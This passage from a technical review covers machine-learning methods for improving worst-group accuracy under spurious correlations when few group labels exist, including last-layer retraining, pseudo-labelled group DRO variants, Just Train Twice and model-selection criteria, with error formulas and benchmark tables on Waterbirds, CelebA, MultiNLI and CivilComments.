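Much the same team later revised that interpretation in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025), which traces the gains on CelebA and CivilComments to a weak baseline. The earlier study had balanced the classes in ordinary training by sampling the smaller class more often. This can damage worst-group accuracy on these two datasets, and retraining repaired the damage. Without class balancing, retraining on equally skewed data brought no clear improvement on any of the four benchmarks.

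Hill and colleagues also varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the retraining set. They kept the amount of data in each stage constant and compared retraining with ordinary training on all the data. Retraining brought significant gains only when the retraining set was better balanced than the training set, and it lowered accuracy when the retraining set was less balanced. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was close to that of a network trained entirely at the retraining set's ratio. Across the ratios, the correlation between the two accuracies averaged above 0.99 on CivilComments and 0.93 on Waterbirds, but only about 0.8 on MultiNLI and 0.75 on CelebA.

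This makes a small group-labelled set attractive, since a few hundred balanced examples can provide much of the benefit of balancing the entire training set. Hill and colleagues also infer that DFR, which uses concept labels, probably sets the upper limit for retraining methods that don't use them. On MultiNLI, however, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, and they cite earlier evidence that the best mix for this dataset contains more majority examples.

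### Retraining on examples where two models disagree

LaBonte and colleagues tried to improve the balance without concept labels through *selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF). Its best version overall compares a fully trained network with a copy saved early in training:

1. Run both networks on the held-out examples and measure how much their predicted probabilities differ.
2. Select the 20, 100 or 500 examples with the largest differences.
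3. Ask an annotator for the task labels of these examples.
4. Continue training the existing last layer on them with balanced classes, instead of starting a new one.

The reasoning is that the two networks usually rely on the spurious concept to different degrees, so they should disagree most where the concept and the task label conflict. Worst-group accuracy was 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA, 79.1% on CivilComments and 70.7% on MultiNLI. The CelebA result is 10 points above class-balanced retraining and 3 points below DFR.

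LaBonte and colleagues write that SELF uses "as few as 20 labels". That count covers task labels, such as blond or non-blond, but not the concept labels used to choose the settings. For images, the researchers tried three set sizes, three learning rates and three early copies of the network, and they chose among the 27 combinations by worst-group accuracy on the other half of the validation set. On CelebA, that half has 9,933 group-labelled images, although SELF was robust when they kept only 1% of those labels.

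The search for minority examples may explain less of the gain than the method's design suggests. On CelebA, only about 2% of the selected images showed blond men (about ten images at the largest set size), compared with 1% of the held-out set and 25% of a balanced set. Choosing the images at random gave 80.2%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three runs. Most of the improvement over class-balanced retraining could therefore come from adjusting the old last layer instead of replacing it, or from using concept labels to choose the settings.

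## Experiments that estimate the missing labels

Pseudo-labels let reweighting methods use every training image, including those without concept labels. They usually come from a *concept predictor*, a model that learns to recognise the spurious concept from a small labelled set. Most methods of this kind share three steps:

1. Train the concept predictor on the labelled examples.
2. Estimate the concept, and therefore the group, for every other training example.
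3. Train the final classifier with a group-based method, usually group DRO, on the estimated groups.

A predictor trained on few labels can label most images correctly, but minority groups are so small that even with a low error rate, the images wrongly assigned to them can outnumber their true members.

### How prediction errors spread

Suppose a training set has 10,000 waterbirds, 100 of them (1%) on land, and the predictor labels the background correctly for 95% of the images on either background. It correctly labels 95 of the waterbirds on land, but it also labels 495 (5%) of the 9,900 on water as being on land. The estimated minority group then has 590 images, and 84% of them show water.

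If r is the error rate and q the minority share, the fraction of the estimated minority group that really belongs there is

(1 − r)q / [(1 − r)q + r(1 − q)]

This equals one half when r = q. If the minority share is 1%, the predictor therefore needs 99% accuracy for half of the examples it assigns to the minority group to belong there, and about 99.9% accuracy for 90% of them to belong there.

The errors weaken the correction but don't reverse it. Giving the two estimated groups of waterbirds equal total weight raises the real minority's share of that weight from 1% to about 8%, not the intended 50%.

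Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *BARACK*, proved a guarantee that depends on the same ratio. With high probability, the final classifier's worst-group loss exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most

r/q + 1/√(qn)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here r is the predictor's highest error rate on any group, q is the share of the rarest group, and n is the number of training examples with or without concept labels. Extra unlabelled examples shrink the second term, while extra labels help by reducing r. In the example above, r/q is 5, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

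With a standard estimate of how r falls as the number of labels m grows, the first term becomes 1/(q√m). The corresponding bound for group DRO trained on the labelled examples alone is 1/√(qm), which is ten times smaller when q is 1%. The worst-case theory therefore gives no reason to estimate the missing labels. But it allows for predictors whose errors fall on exactly the examples where they do the most harm, and the errors of real predictors may not be distributed that way.

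### BARACK with 8 to 64 labels per group

Estimating the missing labels clearly helped in experiments. Sohoni and colleagues labelled the same number of training examples in each group, and the same number again for choosing settings. Their label predictor also takes the task label as input, and without that input the final worst-group accuracy often fell by 10 points or more.

The BARACK experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA and two datasets with a rare subclass and no obvious spurious concept. In one, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below five, and few of the digits are eights. In the other, the task is to tell whether a picture shows an animal or a vehicle, and few of the pictures show aeroplanes. Each cell in the table gives worst-group accuracy (%) for BARACK, then for group DRO trained on the labelled examples alone.

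| Training labels per group | Waterbirds | CelebA | Digits | Animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83.0 / 76.4 | 81.1 / 56.9 | 96.2 / 66.9 | 90.4 / 83.4 |
| 16 | 86.9 / 83.9 | 83.0 / 75.5 | 96.4 / 77.4 | 90.5 / 86.0 |
| 32 | 89.6 / 86.9 | 83.8 / 76.6 | 96.9 / 85.4 | 94.5 / 88.6 |
| 64 | – | 84.3 / 79.0 | 97.4 / 89.6 | 95.2 / 91.7 |
| Group DRO, all labels | 90.9 | 89.3 | 98.6 | 97.0 |

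With 32 labels per group, BARACK scored within about a point of training with full labels on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it gained only three points between 8 and 64 labels per group and remained five points below training with full labels. Comparing BARACK with training on the labelled examples alone overstates its advantage, because that baseline trains a whole network, not just a last layer, on as few as 32 images.

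On CelebA, 64 labels per group comes to 512 labels across the training and validation sets. Sohoni and colleagues drew these examples from groups they already knew, so finding them without that knowledge would take more labels. An annotator who knew only the hair colours would have to label about 2,200 blond people in total to find 64 blond men for each set.

With 32 labels per group, the predictors' lowest accuracy on any group was 86% on CelebA and 68% on the animal and vehicle pictures. To find out why these errors did so little harm to the final classifier, Sohoni and colleagues flipped some of the true group labels at random, matching the predictor's rate of each kind of error. Group DRO trained on these labels did about as well as BARACK, except on the digits with few labels, where BARACK did worse. The predictor's errors were therefore usually no more harmful than random ones.

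A better predictor still helped when labels were very scarce. With eight labels per group on the animal and vehicle pictures, Sohoni and colleagues trained a version of the predictor that also learns from unlabelled images. The predictor's accuracy on the hardest group rose from 42.9% to 83.7%, and the final classifier's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.4% to 94.0%.

### Training the predictor on unlabelled images

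*Spread Spurious Attribute* builds its method, SSA, around such training. The predictor learns from half of the labelled examples and from its own confident predictions on unlabelled ones, and the other half of the labels is used to choose its settings. SSA splits the training set into three parts and labels each part with a predictor trained on the other two, to keep the predictor from merely reinforcing its own predictions.

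Confident guesses come mostly from the large groups. SSA therefore sets a separate confidence threshold for each group, so that each contributes about the same number of examples. With 5% of the CelebA validation labels, these thresholds raised blond men from 0.7% to 29.5% of the examples used to train the predictor.

The error-spreading formula shows a drawback of the thresholds. *Spread Spurious Attribute* reports how often the predictor is right in each group. The last column below applies those rates to the 1,387 blond men and 22,880 blond women in the training set.

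| Validation labels used | Thresholds | Blond men recognised | Blond women labelled as men | Real men in the estimated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | one for all groups | 76.4% | 1.2% | 79% |
| 10% | one per group | 83.6% | 4.9% | 51% |
| 5% | one for all groups | 67.8% | 1.6% | 72% |
| 5% | one per group | 75.7% | 7.3% | 39% |

Using separate thresholds correctly identifies more of the blond men but also mislabels many more women as men. With 5% of the labels, about 1,050 of the 2,720 examples in the estimated blond-male group are men. The final classifier still reached 86.7% accuracy on its worst group, compared with 88.5% for group DRO with every true label. A group with many mislabeled examples is evidently still useful if it contains enough real minority examples.

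### Keeping probabilities

Turning each prediction into a single label discards the predictor's uncertainty. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, keep the probabilities instead. In their method, PG-DRO, a waterbird whose background is land with probability 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a waterbird on land and 0.4 of a waterbird on water. If Qᵢ is the probability that example i belongs to a group and ℓᵢ is its loss, the objective for that group is

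(1/ñ) Σ Qᵢℓᵢ + C/√ñ, where ñ = Σ Qᵢ

PG-DRO minimises the largest of these values over the groups. The term C/√ñ, with a tunable setting C, emphasises small groups. If the probabilities are well calibrated, so that predictions of 60% are right 60% of the time, ñ is close to the true group size. In the example with 10,000 waterbirds, ñ would be about 100 instead of 590. Confident mistakes remain a problem because they count almost fully towards the wrong group.

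Ghosal and Li compared the two approaches using the same predictor, trained on 5% of the validation labels. Using probabilities raised worst-group accuracy from 87.5% to 89.2% on Waterbirds and from 87.5% to 89.4% on CelebA. With other predictors and label counts, the gain ranged from 0 to 3 percentage points. It was larger in a simulation with 4,000 data points, 100 of them labelled, where worst-group accuracy rose from 82.8% to 90.8%.

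PG-DRO's most striking result is on CelebA, where it performed about as well as group DRO with less than 1% of the labels. It reached 89.4% with 988 group-labelled validation images, while group DRO reached 88.7% with 182,637 labelled training and validation images. The difference is small enough to treat as a tie. If blond men were the worst group, the 0.7-point gap amounts to about one of their 180 test images, and group DRO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over three runs.

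### Accuracy from 60 labels upwards

*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* tests whether the estimated labels are necessary. Its method, CROIS, estimates no labels. It trains the network without concept labels, then refits only the last layer with group DRO. CROIS uses half of the labelled examples for refitting and half for choosing settings, while Just Train Twice uses labelled examples only for choosing settings. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) when each method has all, 20%, 10% or 5% of the validation labels.

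| Dataset | Labels | SSA | PG-DRO | CROIS | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,199 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds | about 240 | 88.9 | – | 90.4 | 84.0 |
| Waterbirds | about 120 | 88.9 | 90.3 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | about 60 | 87.1 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 76.0 |
| CelebA | 19,867 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 88.5 | 81.1 |
| CelebA | about 3,970 | 88.9 | – | 89.6 | 81.1 |
| CelebA | about 1,990 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 87.6 | 81.1 |
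| CelebA | about 990 | 86.7 | 89.4 | 87.3 | 82.2 |

With 95% fewer labels, the three methods that fit on the labels lost between 0.6 and 3.1 points. On text, SSA with 5% of the labels had a worst-group accuracy of 76.5% on MultiNLI and 69.5% on the eight-identity version of CivilComments, within half a point of its results with all the labels. With the full validation sets, PG-DRO reached 78.9% and 73.6% on these datasets, and CROIS reached 77.4% and 70.3%.

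Estimating labels improved little on refitting the last layer. At the smallest budgets, PG-DRO scored 1 to 2 points higher than CROIS, and SSA scored slightly lower than CROIS. One likely reason is that CROIS, like DFR, needs the labels only to correct the last layer of a network that has already learned the task. CROIS did need extra tuning at the reduced budgets, but tuning a single layer takes little compute. SSA takes more. On Waterbirds, its three predictors took about nine hours to train, and the final classifier took another 2.3 hours.

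The balanced Waterbirds validation set makes the task look easier than it usually is. A random sample of 60 images from that set contains about seven waterbirds on land, but finding seven in the training set would require labeling about 600 randomly chosen images.

A second CROIS experiment, without this balance, used labels on a random part of the training set and trained the network on the rest. It still used a fully labelled validation set to choose settings. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%).

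| Training images with group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | – | 88.9 | 73.8 | 63.3 |
| 10% | 83.5 | 90.3 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| 30% | 89.6 | 90.6 | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 88.2 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| 100% (group DRO) | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 | 70.5 |

On Waterbirds, about 480 random training labels gave 83.5%, less than the 87.8% from 60 validation labels. Only the validation experiment tuned the settings for each budget, which may explain part of the difference. The Waterbirds experiment could not be run at 5% because the sample contained no images from one minority group. More labels did not always help, because each image set aside for the last layer left one fewer for training the network.

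### Tolerance to wrong labels

Human annotators also make mistakes, which spread in the same way as a predictor's errors. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) randomly flipped up to 20% of the concept labels in the half of the validation set used for retraining. They kept correct labels in the other half, which they used to choose settings. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) after last-layer retraining with group weights. RAD, their own method, does not use the concept labels in the retraining set.

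| Concept labels flipped | CelebA | MultiNLI | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.1 | 74.3 | 95.2 | 90.9 | 81.1 |
| 5% | 82.6 | 69.2 | 94.6 | 91.0 | 81.0 |
| 10% | 82.4 | 66.2 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 80.9 |
| 15% | 81.7 | 65.3 | 93.5 | 90.9 | 80.8 |
| 20% | 78.7 | 65.9 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 80.7 |
| RAD | 83.5 | 68.5 | 94.1 | 92.5 | 81.6 |
| Retraining with no weights | 44.3 | 65.4 | 91.8 | 87.4 | 58.6 |

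On MultiNLI, making 10% of the labels wrong removed nearly all the benefit of weighting. On Waterbirds, even 20% made no difference, because the retraining set is already balanced and flipping labels barely changes the group sizes that determine the weights. CivilComments is also fairly balanced.

Half of CelebA's validation set has about 91 blond men and 1,437 blond women, so flipping even a small share of the gender labels puts many women in the group labelled as blond men. With 5% of the labels flipped, about 54% of that group are men. With 20% flipped, only about 20% are, and group weighting is just 5 points better than balancing only the classes, which gives 73.9%.

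SSA achieved 86.7% even though only 39% of the examples in its estimated group of blond men were correct, so purity alone does not determine the result. The group still contained about 1,050 real blond men, whereas the retraining set in the noise experiment had at most 91. Having more correct examples probably compensates for much of the contamination.

Stromberg and colleagues also analysed a simplified model with unlimited data, two equally large classes and normally distributed embeddings. If each minority group has a share π of the data and annotators flip a fraction p of the concept labels, its apparent share becomes

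(1 − p)π + p(½ − π)

As p approaches one half, the apparent groups become equal in size, so the weights become equal and worst-group accuracy falls smoothly to its level without correction. Weighting and subsampling lose exactly the same amount of accuracy in this model, and their results were close in the experiments.

RAD, short for *regularised annotation of domains*, avoids the wrong labels by inferring which examples belong to the minority. It first fits a linear layer with a very strong ℓ1 penalty, because a model this restricted should rely mainly on the spurious features. It then treats the examples this model misclassifies as the minority and gives them extra weight in a second fit. On CelebA, replacing the ℓ1 penalty in the first fit with a penalty on squared coefficients lowered worst-group accuracy from 83.5% to 68.4%.

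According to the abstract, RAD outperforms methods that use annotations with only 5% noise. On CelebA, this holds for weighting but not for subsampling, which scored 84.1% at that noise level. At 10% noise, RAD outperformed both. RAD also needs thousands of correct labels for choosing settings, which a team with unreliable annotations may not have.

### Vision-language models as annotators

A predictor can use a pretrained model instead of learning the concept from scratch. CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, already produces embeddings that separate many visual features. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, August 2026) uses CLIP for natural images and its medical counterpart, BiomedCLIP, for scans and skin photographs. An expert labels ten images per group, which makes 40 for two classes and two concept values. Without any training, the method averages the labeled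 images' embeddings for each concept value and gives every other image the value whose average is most similar to its own embedding.

Besides Waterbirds, the datasets were CheXpert and ISIC 2020. In CheXpert, the task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious concept is a medical device in the X-ray. In ISIC 2020, the task is to detect skin cancer, and the spurious concept is a ruler in the photograph. Nadir and colleagues scored the estimated labels by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it. The AUC was 95.4% on Waterbirds, 97.3% on CheXpert and 80.9% on ISIC 2020.

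Even at 97.3% accuracy, the estimated minority groups can be badly wrong. CheXpert's training and validation data include 690 X-rays of a collapsed lung without a device, but the method assigned only 307 X-rays to that group, so it missed at least 383. The data also include 221 X-rays with a device and no disease, but the method assigned 344 to that group, so at least 123 of those were wrong. Both groups are small compared with their classes, so relatively few errors can distort them.

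The estimated labels were nevertheless very useful. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) for three classifiers built on the same embeddings.

| Classifier | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 58.1 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| Logistic regression, estimated groups weighted | 79.4 | 71.0 | 58.6 |
| SpurCon | 87.1 | 73.0 | 65.0 |

Simple weighting with the estimated groups accounts for most of the gain, especially on the medical data. SpurCon adds a small network that pulls together the embeddings of images from the same class, most strongly for pairs that show the same patient but differ in the spurious concept. On Waterbirds, it uses the bird's species in place of the patient, information that most debiasing methods do not have.

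SpurCon also uses estimated labels to choose its settings, so 40 is close to the total number of labels it uses. When Nadir and colleagues varied the number of labelled images on Waterbirds, using more than ten per group brought little improvement. But they did not count the labels needed to find suitable images. Only 1.3% of the disease-free X-rays in CheXpert show a device, so a random search for ten would take nearly 800 labels.

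They then corrupted labels on ISIC 2020. Worst-group accuracy was 64.0% with 10% of the expert's labels wrong and 58.9% with 20% wrong. Errors in the estimated labels lowered it further, to 60.8% at 10% and 54.7% at 20%, which is below weighted logistic regression with uncorrupted estimates. Averaging 20 embeddings probably dilutes the expert's mistakes, whereas errors introduced after the estimation go directly into training. These figures are imprecise because the smallest test group has 27 images and results varied by about 4 points between runs.

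In 2023, Ghosal and Li tested a zero-shot predictor, which needs no labelled examples of the concept. Combined with PG-DRO, it gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, about the same as with 5% of the validation labels. They list this version as using no group labels, but also state that they selected models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. General models also recognise the concepts in these datasets, backgrounds and sex, easily. The ruler in ISIC 2020 is a harder case, where even 20 labelled examples per concept value gave poor estimates.

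### Labelling the concept instead of the examples

Another way to avoid annotating the dataset is to collect separate pictures of the concept. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, generated 50 images for each concept value with Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text. Their method, Concept DRO, uses these 100 images as follows:

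1. Train a network on the task in the ordinary way.
2. Compute its embeddings of the generated images and fit a linear classifier that separates the two concept values.
3. Measure how closely the embedding of each training and validation image aligns with the direction this classifier uses.
4. Split the images into two clusters by this score, which gives each one an estimated concept label.
5. Run group DRO on the estimated groups, and use the estimated groups in the validation set to choose the stopping point.

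Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy 1.7 points above SSA with 5% of the validation labels on Waterbirds, and 1.3 points above it on CelebA. Their lead over Just Train Twice, which used all the validation labels, was 5 points on Waterbirds and 6.5 on CelebA. They also found that smaller and noisier sets of generated images remained effective.

Concept DRO replaces labels with knowledge about the data. For Waterbirds, the researchers generated pictures of bamboo trees, broadleaf trees, oceans and lakes because they knew these were the backgrounds in the dataset. Someone who knew only that backgrounds might be a problem would have to write vaguer prompts. The approach also requires the network to respond to generated pictures much as it does to real ones.

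Concept removal uses the same linear classifier as step 2 to find the directions it deletes. Pictures of empty landscapes contain no birds, so their backgrounds do not correlate with the type of bird. Such pictures could help concept removal with entanglement, which more labels from the original dataset often cannot fix. Generated portraits might bring entanglement back. If the prompt for a female celebrity produces more blond faces than the prompt for a male one, the estimated direction for sex will include hair colour.

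## Experiments on small validation sets

Methods that train without concept labels usually still need them to choose their settings. *Just Train Twice* is the clearest example, and it also tests what happens when few or no labels are available for this choice.

### How Just Train Twice works

The method, JTT for short, has two stages:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for T passes through the data, and collect the training examples it misclassifies.
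2. Train a new network on the full training set, with each of these examples repeated λ times.

A briefly trained network tends to classify images correctly when bird and background match, so its mistakes should include many minority images. On Waterbirds, it misclassified about 257 images, including 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (19% of the mistakes). With λ = 100, waterbirds on land make up about 16% of the images the second network trains on, up from 1.2%.

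More than half of the mistakes were waterbirds on water, which follow the spurious correlation but belong to the rarer class. Removing these waterbirds from the repeated images lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

JTT needs values for T, λ, the learning rate, the penalty on large coefficients and the stopping point. On Waterbirds, the search covered three values of T and three pairs of learning rate and penalty for each λ, and training could stop at any point up to 300 passes. Worst-group accuracy on the labelled validation set determined the choice among these options.

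A poor choice of T can make JTT worse than ordinary training. In *Just Mix Once*, Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 72.6% for ordinary training. JTT reached 67.5% with T = 20, 86.9% with T = 40 and 86.7% with T = 60.

The conference abstract of *Just Train Twice* states that JTT closes 85% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. The paper itself gives 75%, which matches the average of its results on Waterbirds (75%), CelebA (81%), MultiNLI (48%) and CivilComments (95%). The CivilComments result is weak evidence that JTT's search for minority examples helps, because balancing the classes alone also came close to group DRO there.

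### Choosing settings by average accuracy

*Just Train Twice* repeated the selection using average validation accuracy for JTT and two other methods that train without concept labels, CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure. CVaR DRO minimises the loss on the hardest fraction of the examples. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside the final one and gives more weight to examples that are hard for the biased network. The table shows worst-group test accuracy (%).

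| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Without group labels for selection, all three methods did worse than ordinary training tuned with group labels, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA.

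Average accuracy gives minority groups too little influence. If groups are weighted by their share of the training data, raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 62% to 87% would add only 0.3 points to the average. A loss of 0.4 points on landbirds on land would cancel that gain.

*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) identifies a second problem. As a network unlearns its reliance on the background, its accuracy on the majority groups can fall temporarily, even while its accuracy on the minority groups rises. This lowers average accuracy, so a rule that stops training when the average falls keeps the more biased network.

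They measure the effect of missing group labels with the *price of unawareness*, which is the best worst-group test accuracy among all the settings tried, divided by the worst-group test accuracy of the setting with the highest average validation accuracy. A value of 1 means that missing group labels don't lower worst-group test accuracy. The results in the table imply values of at least 1.4 on Waterbirds and 2.0 on CelebA for JTT, and at least 1.8 and 3.2 for Learning from Failure.

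Having fewer settings to tune can reduce this loss. Giannone and colleagues replace JTT's repetition with blends of two images from the same class, one that the first network misclassified and one that it got right, so λ needs no tuning. With selection by average accuracy, their method reached 83.0% on Waterbirds with T = 40 and 82.2% with T = 60, about four points below JTT tuned with group labels. Its accuracy still depended on T, falling to 72.9% with T = 20.

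### Sampling error and the best of many settings

Group labels help only if the selection set has enough minority examples. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is a, the standard error of the accuracy measured on n examples is

√(a(1 − a)/n)

At a true accuracy of 90%, this is 2.2 points with CelebA's 182 validation images of blond men and 9.5 points with ten images.

The search makes the problem worse, because picking the highest score favours settings that scored well by chance. Suppose one of 27 settings has a true worst-group accuracy of 90% and the other 26 have 75%. The table shows what happens if their errors are independent and ties are broken at random.

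| Minority examples | Chance of choosing the best setting | Mean measured accuracy of the choice | Mean true accuracy of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 99% | 78% |
| 182 | over 99% | 90% | 90% |

With ten validation examples, the search usually picks one of the worse settings, with nearly perfect validation accuracy. Real searches are less noisy than this because all settings are tested on the same images and tend to get the same ones wrong. But the selected model's validation accuracy is still too optimistic, and an unbiased estimate requires separate test data.

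Taking the lowest accuracy over several groups causes an error in the opposite direction, because a low score by chance in one group can make a model look worse than it is. If two groups of ten examples both have a true accuracy of 90%, the lower of the two measured accuracies averages 85%.

With so much noise, a less relevant but more stable criterion can work better. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compared tuning by total loss with tuning by worst-group loss on simulated data designed to make the two conflict. Tuning by worst-group loss improved the worst group with 26,000 training points, but with 260 it could give a higher worst-group loss than tuning by total loss.

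### Tests with smaller selection sets

*Just Train Twice* reduced its selection sets to a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of their size. The table adds the expected number of examples in the smallest group of a random subset and the standard error at a true accuracy of 90%.

| Dataset | Selection images | In the smallest group | Standard error (points) | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
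| Waterbirds | 1,199 | 133 | 2.6 | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | about 240 | about 27 | 5.8 | 84.0% |
| Waterbirds | about 120 | about 13 | 8.2 | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | about 60 | about 7 | 11.6 | 76.0% |
| CelebA | 19,867 | 182 | 2.2 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | about 3,970 | about 36 | 5.0 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | about 1,990 | about 18 | 7.0 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | about 990 | about 9 | 9.9 | 82.2% |

A smaller selection set affects accuracy only if it changes which model is selected, so accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the set shrinks. The three identical results on CelebA suggest that the same model was selected each time. The smallest set probably picked a different model, which happened to do slightly better. The gain of 1.1 points amounts to correctly classifying two more of the 180 blond men in the test set.

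On Waterbirds, the choice made with about 60 images lowered performance by 10.7 points. A single result at each size is not enough to estimate how often such a bad choice occurs. Repeating the selection on many random subsets would provide an estimate without training more networks.

### Why SELF worked with 1% of the selection labels

LaBonte and colleagues went further with SELF, which adjusts a network's last layer on images where two versions of the network disagree. They cut its selection set to 1% of its original size, leaving six images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA, and accuracy did not fall much.

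They do not say how they drew these images. If they drew them at random, a sample of 99 CelebA images would have about a 40% chance of including no blond men, and would otherwise usually include only one or two. Six random images from the Waterbirds selection set would have only about a 19% chance of covering all four groups. A group-balanced sample of 99 CelebA images would include about 25 blond men, but finding them would require labeling about 2,700 randomly chosen images.

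If the 99 images were drawn at random, accuracy on blond men can't have reliably guided the choice of settings, but accuracy on the other groups may have been enough. In the results of *Just Train Twice*, an ordinary network recognised 47.2% of blond men and 89.1% of blond women, and its accuracy on both non-blond groups was at least 95%. Blond women are therefore likely to be the worst group in a selection set without blond men, and 99 random images include about 14 of them. A setting that makes the classifier predict "blond" more often raises accuracy on both blond women and blond men.

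The 27 settings in SELF's search may also have given similar results, because SELF starts from a trained last layer and, for images, adjusts it for only 250 steps. If so, the test shows that SELF is easy to tune, but not that 99 labels are enough to identify the best setting of a more sensitive method such as JTT.

Even for SELF, the test covers only the choices included in the search. It doesn't cover the formula that measures how much the two networks disagree, which someone applying SELF to new data might also have to choose. When LaBonte and colleagues changed this formula, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 83.9% to 72.9%.

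### Replacing group labels with a proxy

Many published comparisons avoid the problem by giving every method a labelled selection set. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) gives one even to methods designed to work without group labels. This makes the comparison consistent, but the results don't show how well those methods would work without labels.

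The main alternative is *worst-class accuracy*, the accuracy on the class where the classifier does worst, which requires only task labels. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested it in a comparison of 20 methods on 12 datasets, with more than 10,000 trained models. One experiment compared several criteria for when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each criterion lost compared with the best possible stopping point. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the class accuracies, and F1 combines the fraction of a class's members that the classifier finds with the fraction of its predictions of that class that are correct.

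| Criterion | CelebA | CivilComments | CheXpert | Mean of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Worst-class F1 | 13.4 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Average accuracy | 18.6 | 13.7 | 30.9 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy did best on average, but the loss on CelebA had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the loss was sometimes much larger than 5 points.

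Yang and colleagues also chose all the settings by worst-class accuracy. They report that this lowered worst-group accuracy by less than two points on average compared with selection by group labels. But with settings chosen this way, JTT had lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training on CelebA (48.3% versus 57.6%), CivilComments and MultiNLI. JTT did slightly better than ordinary training on Waterbirds (71.2% versus 69.1%).

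These results are far below the 86.7% and 81.1% that the JTT paper reports with group labels. The missing labels may not explain the whole difference, because Yang and colleagues tried only 16 random combinations of settings per method. Still, a small average loss over many methods and datasets does not reliably predict how much a sensitive method will lose.

Worst-class accuracy helps on CelebA because the worst group, blond men, belongs to the rare blond class, where the classifier already does worse. It measures accuracy on blond men only indirectly, since they make up 6% of the blond people in the validation set. Raising accuracy on blond men by 34 points would raise accuracy on the blond class by 2 points.

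Using worst-class accuracy as the proxy can also lead to choosing the wrong model. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of the images in each of two classes. A classifier that uses only the background has a worst-class accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A classifier that is right 90% of the time in every group scores 90% on both measures, so selecting by worst-class accuracy would pick the background classifier.

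Recent studies still select models without group labels. *Rank2Replace* (2026) uses the sum of balanced accuracy and the average F1 over classes. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) shows how such selection can fail. Its group-free rule chose the same correction strength as minimising validation loss. Compared with a matched control, average accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but worst-group accuracy fell by 12.6 (confidence interval 3.7 to 21.6). The paper concludes that anyone aiming for worst-group accuracy needs either group labels or a proxy they can justify.

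Another option is to measure worst-group accuracy on groups that the model infers. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses this to decide how many rounds of its method to run. The method stops when the estimated accuracy falls more than 1.96 standard errors below the best so far, with the standard error calculated from the size of the smallest group. If the best accuracy is 82%, that allows a drop of 6.5 points with 133 examples in the smallest group, but 24 points with ten. The rule avoids reacting to noise, but with a very small group it will also miss a serious decline.

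### Choosing settings or fitting the last layer

A team with a few group labels can use them to choose settings, to fit the last layer, or both. JTT uses all of its labels to choose settings, while CROIS splits them between the two uses. CROIS beat JTT with every number of labels tested, down to about 60 on Waterbirds and 990 on CelebA.

LaBonte and colleagues compared DFR with SELF at smaller label budgets. They fixed the settings of their version of DFR in advance, so it used group labels only for fitting, while SELF used them only for choosing settings. When each method had half the validation set, DFR was about 3 points ahead on two benchmarks and roughly level on the other two, but it lost more accuracy than SELF when only 1% of the labels were left.

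This difference makes sense because choosing among 27 settings can do no worse than the worst of them, so even a random choice is safe if all 27 are reasonable. Fitting more than 2,000 coefficients to six images has no such limit, unless a strong penalty keeps the new layer close to one that already works.

SELF also had more data at the smallest budget, where it could still train on up to 500 images with task labels, while DFR's retraining set had only six Waterbirds images or 99 CelebA images. Some of SELF's advantage could therefore come from the extra task labels. A fairer test would let DFR use the remaining images with class balancing, or give both methods the same number of training images.

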